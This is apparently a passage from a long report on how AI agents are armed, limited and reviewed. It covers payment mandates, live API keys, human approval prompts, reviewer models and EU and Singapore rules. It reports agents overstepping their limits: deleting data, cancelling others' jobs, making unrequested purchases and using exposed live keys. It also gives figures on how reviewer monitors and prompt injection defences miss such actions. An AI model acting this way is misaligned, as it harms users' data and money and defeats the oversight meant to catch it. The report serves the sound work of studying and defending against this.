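AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but the expiry date is optional, so a user can sign a mandate that never expires.

The cap's units could also be confused. AP2 defines the cap in cents, so 20000 means $200, but an example in the same document sets a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If the trusted surface displayed 20000 as $200 and the credential provider read it as $20,000, the agent's limit would be 100 times the one the user approved. The display of the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had a similar flaw.

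The agent could also use one mandate twice. Two separate orders for the sneakers would each meet every limit, so someone has to check whether the first has already used up the authorisation. AP2 makes this mainly the shopping agent's responsibility. The agent must not use the mandate again unless it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Credential providers and processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. The documentation suggests using ordinary code to check each purchase before it can be signed with the agent's key. That code is part of the agent's own harness, so the protection depends on the developer building it properly.

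Disarming is less developed than arming. AP2 recommends that shopping agents notify users of purchases and let them manage their active mandates, but it leaves others to design a way to manage mandates through an outside wallet or bank app. A user who changes their mind may therefore have to cancel the mandate through the agent's own app, even if that app is the source of the problem.

### What a signature cannot prevent

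If Fowler had signed an open mandate for a dozen eggs from Instacart for at most $35, the $31.43 order would have passed every check. AP2's limits cover amounts, merchants, items, dates and means of payment, but none can specify "cheapest", and Instacart cannot verify what other shops charge.

One example in the documentation is a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but the seat location is harder because the limit on items relies on a list of acceptable ones, so somebody would have to list the good seats in advance. A merchant that is unsure can ask the user to confirm, but the tickets may have sold out by then.

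AP2 guarantees only that the limits the user signed will bound the worst outcome if the agent chooses badly. If a user sets a high cap to avoid missing the tickets, the agent could spend the full amount on seats behind a pillar.

A signature also can't guarantee that the agent based the purchase on accurate information. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Mandate* that AP2 protects a purchase from tampering after the signature, but product descriptions and messages from other agents influence it beforehand. If those are false, the agent may draft a mandate for something the user doesn't want, and the signature then protects the wrong purchase. The user may notice the problem on the trusted surface, though people who approve many requests tend to read them less carefully. The paper catalogues 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and describes countermeasures. It rates eight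 of the threats high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and the team demonstrated all eight on a test system.

A mandate restricts an agent only if someone requires it. Operator bought the eggs through an ordinary web page with a saved card, so AP2 would have made no difference. UCP (2026), the specification of a shopping protocol that AP2 can plug into, requires a checkout to fail without mandates, but only once both sides have agreed to use AP2. If a user signs careful mandates but also leaves the agent logged in to a shop with a saved card, the agent can still pay there without those limits.

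### Tokens and sessions

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced a rival scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month as AP2. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, it connects the AI's interface directly to the merchant's checkout and to a single payment system, Stripe's. Stripe's token for these purchases is valid for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. This covers three of the limits in the sneaker example and is much simpler, since one company issues and enforces the token. But the token doesn't list the goods, so it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a different pair from the same shop.

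Other designs arm the agent for a session. On 6 October 2026, the software company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which it is developing with Meta and several other companies. According to Neely's *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026), the customer gives an agent either read-only or write access to a company's services, and that company decides what the agent can do there.

Read-only access is a proper disarmed mode and would have been enough for Fowler's price search. Write access is much broader than a mandate, because it isn't tied to a particular item or amount. Sierra has mentioned more detailed permissions and payments as possible extensions. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, expects most customers to accept whatever permissions the service recommends. If so, a service that recommends write access will leave most of its customers' agents armed.

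### Test and live keys

Payment companies have long offered developers a simpler form of arming. A Stripe account has test keys and live keys. The same program makes simulated charges to test cards when it uses a test key, and charges real customers when it uses a live one. Stripe enforces the difference. Secret keys begin with `sk_test_` or `sk_live_`, so a developer can tell the mode from the key itself.

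An agent that builds or repairs a shop's checkout page should therefore have only the test key, which lets it practise charges and refunds without moving any money. But if someone leaves the live key in a file the agent can read, as happened with the hosting token at PocketOS, the agent can arm itself with that key. An unrestricted live key also gives far more authority than a mandate, since whoever holds it can charge or refund any amount the account allows. Stripe lets developers create restricted keys, but the developers have to choose the restrictions.

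Test keys don't help an agent that buys from other companies, because a real shop won't accept test payments. A shopping agent is disarmed only if it has no usable means of payment. Developers can still rehearse purchases with AP2, whose sample programs use simulated payment companies.

### Few shops use mandates yet

Aviv and colleagues, who published their analysis in August 2026, couldn't find a complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own. The known failures of AP2 therefore come from laboratory tests. Earlier researchers had found that malicious content could influence what a shopping agent recommended despite signed mandates, and that an attacker could reuse mandates under version 0.1. Version 0.2 fixes some of these problems. None of this work shows how often real purchases would go wrong.

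Adoption of UCP, the surrounding shopping protocol, is also low. In *Explaining UCP*, Rijo (2026) counted 26 sites in September. Those sites may not use mandates, since AP2's documentation recommends adding mandates to UCP mainly for purchases made while the user is absent. PayPal's 2025 announcement was mostly plans and pilots.

Mastercard has given FIDO its own framework, Verifiable Intent, and a working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa is drawing on both this and Google's standard, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. This could lead to a common standard, but PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

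In the meantime, a user can give a shopping agent a prepaid card with a small balance and remove any other saved cards from the accounts it uses. The card company then caps the agent's total spending, even at shops that don't support mandates. A card with $20 on it would probably have stopped the Instacart order.

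## Can people be relied on to approve, or should a reviewer model do it?

Signed mandates and approval prompts both depend on a person reading the request and refusing it if something is wrong. In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, it published a large test of how often people do this.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

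Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. The reviewer model behind auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic reported that the model alone caught 800 commands and the tester alone caught six. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer model blocked it | Reviewer model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

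Requiring both the model and the tester to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person clicking through prompts therefore adds very little as a backup to the model.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, the loss of attention to a warning that keeps reappearing. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers approved the commands, because about 83% did so even early on. Some may have already formed the habit in their own work.

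### Would people do better on their own systems?

The testers had nothing to lose, and someone who assumes a test environment is disposable may sensibly approve a deletion there but refuse the same command on their own laptop. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, three of whom said they pay less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment.

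An independent experiment suggests that low stakes aren't the whole explanation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these, although they had nothing at stake either.

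The participants had an easier job, though, because the prompts described each action in plain words. More than a third of the actions were also overreach, so they had good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a stream of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work with a coding agent.

For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved those seven actions 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. But if a reviewer model passes doubtful cases to a person, the result still depends on that person's decisions.

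Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It advertises that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its announcement doesn't list the planted commands or give the number of harmless commands the reviewer model blocked in the same test. That number matters because a model that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that people tire of confirmations, but he notes that the model still let 11% of the planted commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

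### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. The company suggests that many users approve them by reflex.

That may be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. If one command in 500 were dangerous, a person with perfect judgement would approve 99.8%. Reviewer models approve about as often as people do. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests in OpenAI's internal use, and Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's approves about 96%.

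Many users choose to see fewer approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. These users might well refuse a dangerous command if they saw it, but they had made it less likely that they would be asked.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

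People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Of the others, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

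Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions without close review, against 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Both surveys relied on volunteers, who may well understate how carelessly they approve actions.

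Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have slightly more serious harm per session overall.

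### Do people judge plans better than commands?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its permission requests. Perhaps people judge a few large decisions better than many small ones. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and users have fewer plans than permission requests to read.

But neither a high rejection rate nor a high approval rate shows how good users' judgement is, since users may reject more plans because more plans are wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong software library might still miss a deletion later in the plan.

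Yan's third group set one broad rule in advance for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". These participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach, the least of the three groups. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

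A direct test would show some users a harmful step within a plan and others the same step in a single prompt, but no such experiment seems to exist. For now, the 39% is evidence that people engage with plans. They have to do that to judge a plan well, but they could still miss a harmful step.

### How a reviewer model decides

A reviewer model receives the pending action, part of the session's history and a written policy, and returns "allow" or "block". In Claude Code, reading files, editing files inside the project and anything covered by the user's narrower rules go ahead without review.

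Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern.

1. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and gives a one-word answer. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
2. If that answer is "block", the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. It works out what the command would really do, whether a rule prohibits it, whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised it.
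3. It should block this command. The request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
4. The refusal and the reason go back to the agent, which can look for a safer method or ask the user.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the reviewer so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because a file or web page could contain planted instructions. As a result, when the agent cancels a job called `abc123`, the reviewer can't tell whether that name came from a real list or the agent made it up.

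Other companies made different choices:

| Product | Which actions the reviewer judges | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Those that no rule or built-in exemption already allows | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| Codex | Those that need approval, mainly to go beyond the sandbox | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and tool results; it can also run read-only checks |
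| Cursor | Those that neither a list of allowed commands nor the sandbox covers | The action in context; it can also open and search the project's files |

Cursor's reviewer can open a script to check what it does before allowing it to run. Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases through the reviewer repeatedly. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear, and they tightened it.

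### What the companies' tests found

Before launching auto mode, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff. The reviewer's quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding a second check cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% (about nine actions). With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

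In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which goes beyond what the user asked for.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the reviewer's refusals can be wrong when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones. It therefore makes sense to return a refusal to the agent and let the session continue.

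Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks before and after the changes. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows little about how much a reviewer helps Claude, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without one. None of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, which has a reviewer, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which doesn't. The reviewer's effect is clearer for Codex, where attacks on one OpenAI model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer. OpenAI updated its reviewer after the test.

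### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 needed to go beyond it. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, a person would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox was a large part of the reason for so few prompts, because it made review unnecessary for almost 93% of the actions. It limited the damage those actions could do, but an agent can still delete unsaved work inside the project folder.

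The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, but another OpenAI test allows a rough estimate. In that test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. If it does equally well on real actions and all seven denials were right, about 7.75 actions deserved denial (7 ÷ 0.903), so it wrongly approved fewer than one. If it catches only half of real cases, it wrongly approved seven. Synthetic cases can be easier to recognise than real ones, so the first estimate may be too optimistic.

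Both companies caution that their reviewers can make mistakes and don't guarantee safety.

### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Independent tests have produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files without specifying exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because agents sometimes edited project files instead of running a command, and those edits never reached the reviewer. Of the actions that went too far and did reach it, the reviewer still missed 70.3%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks.

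*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why reviewers approve actions that exceed the agent's authority. The researchers ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and the three tools' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of such actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's. The benchmark's answer key counts this as unauthorized because it permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit.

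Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Bad actions approved, original request | Bad actions approved, limits stated | Good actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42%, then 2% |
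| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The agents also improved when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, and none of them proposed an action that went too far in 384 runs. By contrast, replacing the reviewer with a stronger model had not helped Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the harness treated every refusal as a block.

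The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will sometimes forget a limit or state it badly. Even when a user does state a limit, the reviewer may still approve an action that breaks it. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. It approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk.

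Stating the limits also changes what a reviewer needs to see. With limits stated, models that saw only the request and the tool calls missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, because they couldn't tell from a job number who owned the job. When they could also see the tool results, they missed 4%. Anthropic had found that its reviewer got worse at catching overreach when it was also shown the agent's messages and tool results, but its test cases didn't include such precise limits.

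These results suggest that the user should specify what the agent may act on, and a reviewer model should check each command against that. Only the user knows whose files they meant, and no reviewer can reliably guess. But people are bad at checking the fiftieth command, while a reviewer model checks it as carefully as the first. The furniture retailer's employee specified which records she meant once, in her list of records to delete.

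### Do lights and labels help?

A visible signal could help people notice that an agent is armed, but the relevant experiments tested other devices. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice the light that comes on when a laptop's webcam is recording. On average, 45% noticed it while working on the computer, but only 5% did while doing a task on paper in front of it. Adding symbols to the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%.

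A better signal can therefore make a large difference, though even the improved one failed with about four in ten people whose attention was elsewhere. Someone who starts an agent and then turns to other work is in much the same position. An agent's mode indicator also helps only if the user both notices it and knows what the mode permits.

People also forget to return a device to its safe state. In *Smart Webcam Cover*, Do, Park and colleagues found that 61.5% of 200 users sometimes forgot to put the cover back on their webcam. Their cover opens only when the user presses a button and closes itself when the camera is no longer in use. An agent that needs a person to arm it and disarms itself after the job follows the same pattern.

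Webcam covers are also easier to trust than webcam lights. According to *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), many people distrust the lights because attackers can suppress them, while anyone can see that tape blocks the lens. A mode label on a screen can mislead people as the light at Three Mile Island did. Removing the agent's credential is more like taping over the lens, because the agent then can't take actions that require the credential, even if the label is wrong.

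In research cited by *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), displays of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but could also give them false confidence.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people know which mode their AI agent is in, or whether a light, colour or banner reduces their mistakes. The closest evidence comes from incident reports. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) analysed 30 cases that users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had reported publicly. In 17 of them, the control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. Only three cases involved the failure of a control that the user had understood correctly. One user switched on a "demo mode" for screen sharing, and it silently disabled their project permissions for three days while the product's own diagnostic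 reported no problem.

No user reported noticing a problem before the action began in any of the 30 cases, and in 16 the user noticed only after the damage. This is partly because of how Yan chose the cases, since people who spot a problem in time have less reason to report it. One person also coded all the cases. The cases therefore can't show how often users are wrong about the mode. To measure that, a company could interrupt people at random during real sessions, ask what their agent can do at that moment without their approval, and compare the answers with what the harness would allow.

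## Do laws and standards require AI agents to have such modes?

EU law regulates how people switch a dangerous machine between modes, but has no comparable rule for an agent that deletes data. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require that people can oversee and stop certain AI systems. Official guidance for agents goes further by recommending approvals and limits, but it is voluntary.

### Machines with several modes

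EU machinery law sets "essential health and safety requirements" that a machine must meet before a manufacturer can sell it in the EU. These requirements are currently in Directive 2006/42/EC. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces that directive on 20 January 2027.

Section 1.2.5 of the requirements covers the choice of mode and is the source of the lockable selector on the welding robot. The selected mode has to override every other mode, but not the emergency stop. The section applies only if the manufacturer has designed the machine for modes "requiring different protective measures and/or work procedures", so it doesn't require a machine to have several modes. The robot standard ISO 10218-1 is stricter, since it requires both a manual and an automatic mode.

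Some work is only possible with a guard open or a protective device switched off. The mode selector then has to do four things at once:

- disable all other modes;
- allow hazardous functions only through controls that need sustained action, such as the enabling device on a teach pendant;
- allow them only under reduced risk, for example at low speed, and prevent hazards from linked sequences of movements;
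- prevent anyone from triggering a hazardous function through the machine's sensors, on purpose or by accident.

The fourth condition addresses accidents like the one that killed Regina Elsea, whose colleagues were clearing a sensor fault when the robot restarted. If a manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, the selector has to activate other measures that make the work area safe.

Other requirements apply whatever modes a machine has. It may start, or restart after a stop, "only by voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose". The exception is that a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Almost every machine also needs an emergency stop that works in all modes and acts "without creating additional risks". Cutting the power to a humanoid wouldn't qualify if the robot would then fall on someone.

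Manufacturers must comply with the law, but the robot standard is, in CEN's words, "one voluntary means of conforming". Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a robot built to the relevant clauses meets the matching legal requirements.

CEN matched the standard's clauses to the old directive, so the standard also needs checking against the new regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023) lists the differences to help standards committees with such checks.

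### What the new regulation adds for machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy, but none requires an additional mode.

The control system must not make such a machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". This resembles arming an agent within set limits, except that the manufacturer sets the limits during design rather than a user setting them for each job. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, so that the authorities can check compliance.

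For all machines, the regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes them. It explicitly includes changes made during a learning phase. A robot therefore may not raise its own speed limit through learning, and similarly, an agent should not be able to arm itself.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell operators in an understandable way "what it is going to do and why". Explaining why is harder. A robot can reliably show where its arm is about to move, but a reason written by a language model may be wrong, as it was in several of the deletion cases.

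The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. The assessment also determines which other requirements apply.

The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a robot run by a language model that stops learning before delivery. A manufacturer could argue that the extra requirements don't apply. The general requirements would still apply, including the rule that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

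### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its obligations on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
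- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires a stop control and a way to override the system, but it doesn't require armed and disarmed modes. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law exempts some uses in areas such as policing and border control.

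An agent that is always armed could therefore comply if a competent person is watching and can stop it. Such supervision would have been little help at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. The power to reverse an output also helps little if the output was a deletion and no backup exists.

Article 14 could be read more strictly, because it also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could conclude that oversight of an agent that takes irreversible actions is effective only if a person approves those actions beforehand. But this would be an interpretation of the article, whereas machinery law explicitly specifies the selector.

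### Which agents it covers, and when

A system is high-risk because of either its use or its role in a regulated product. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk uses. Some systems in these fields are exempt because they pose no significant risk, but the provider must document that assessment.

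This classification depends little on how much an agent can do. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if it can only read and propose, while one that can erase every customer record normally isn't, because maintaining a customer database is not on the list. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants can make it a high-risk system and so take on the provider's obligations.

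Article 14 was originally due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The recitals explaining the delay mention no change to Article 14's requirements.

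If a provider put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies often update the agents they sell, so it will matter a great deal whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change.

To avoid overlapping rules, the omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover only AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine product.

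The omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only automates a task or makes it more convenient doesn't qualify. An AI that plans a robot's welds could therefore fall outside the new requirements, while one that detects people near the robot would fall within them.

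### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance on agents. The framework launched on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA updated it in June. It is voluntary, although IMDA says organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Users should also be able to set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The system should refuse an action if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written justification before the approver decides.

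The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs for its task. Permissions should generally be "scoped, time- or session-bound, non-transferable", and no one should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The framework also recommends that organisations "design mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline" when the agents malfunction. An organisation that followed all of this would have most of the parts of a disarmed mode with temporary arming, but the recommendations don't include a single state that everyone can see and switch.

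Two companies' accounts in the framework show how differently organisations can put this into practice. Dayos, which automates business software, scored its IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether the action is reversible, and whether a person could realistically review it:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user who made the request confirms |
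| 30% | Correcting links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer has to approve |
| 10% | Changes to production or security settings | Nothing |

The agent is permanently disarmed for the last group. The first group is more questionable. Dayos rates password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor requests one, changing the password again won't recover any data they have copied.

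Terminal 3, a data privacy company, arms its payroll agent for one monthly run at a time. The head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the expense limits and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Both companies are describing their own systems, and neither reports a failure rate.

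IMDA also recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Low rejection rates are as hard to interpret here as in Claude Code, so an organisation would learn more by planting a few dangerous requests, as Anthropic did.

In the United States, NIST was still consulting in early 2026. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative would promote industry-led standards, support open-source protocols and advance research on agents' security and identity. The site also reported that a separate concept paper sought input on how to identify and authorise agents and audit their actions. At that stage, neither project required armed and disarmed modes, a stop control or human approval.

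NIST has also proposed "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, including single agents and groups of agents. The overlays focus on keeping information confidential, intact and available, so they could cover an agent that deletes a database. US federal agencies generally have to use the underlying catalogue, but it is voluntary for most private companies.

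### A robot arm and a database agent in the same company

Suppose the furniture retailer from the first example is in the EU and also makes its own chairs with a welding robot. In February 2027, it buys the robot and the agent that deletes old customer records. The table compares what binding machinery law requires for the robot with what Singapore's voluntary guidance recommends for the agent.

| Matter | Welding robot: EU law | Database agent: Singapore's guidance |
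|---|---|---|
| Changing mode | A lockable selector with one mode per position, or another method that restricts who can use certain functions | Permissions limited by task and by time or session |
| Starting | A deliberate action on a control, with a limited exception in automatic mode | Human approval before permanent deletion |
| Stopping | A normal stop, and an emergency stop that works in every mode | A way to take the agent offline |
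| Lost connection | No unexpected start, and no failure to stop | Refusal if the approver can't be reached |
| Risk assessment | Compulsory for the manufacturer | Recommended for the company using the agent |

Machinery law doesn't cover the agent, because the law defines a machine as having linked parts, at least one of which moves, and a hazard as something that could injure people or damage their health. Article 14 of the AI Act wouldn't cover the agent even after December 2027, because clearing out customer records isn't a high-risk use. The Act does require the company to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the omnibus weakened. Training might help the employee who arms the agent, but trained pilots still misread their aircraft's modes.

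The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does protect the customer records. The company has to keep personal data secure and be able to restore access to it after an incident, and accidentally destroying the data counts as a breach. These rules give the company good reason to keep backups and restrict the agent's credential, but they don't specify how to arm the agent or show that it is armed. The company could choose an advisory mode, but if a regulator later objected, it would have to defend that choice as appropriate to the risk.

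If the company also connected the agent to the welding robot, machinery law would apply to what the agent could make the robot do. Under that law, connecting a remote device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, so a mistaken command from the agent shouldn't be able to start the arm while the technician is inside the cell. The law wouldn't stop the same agent from deleting all the customer records without anyone turning a key.
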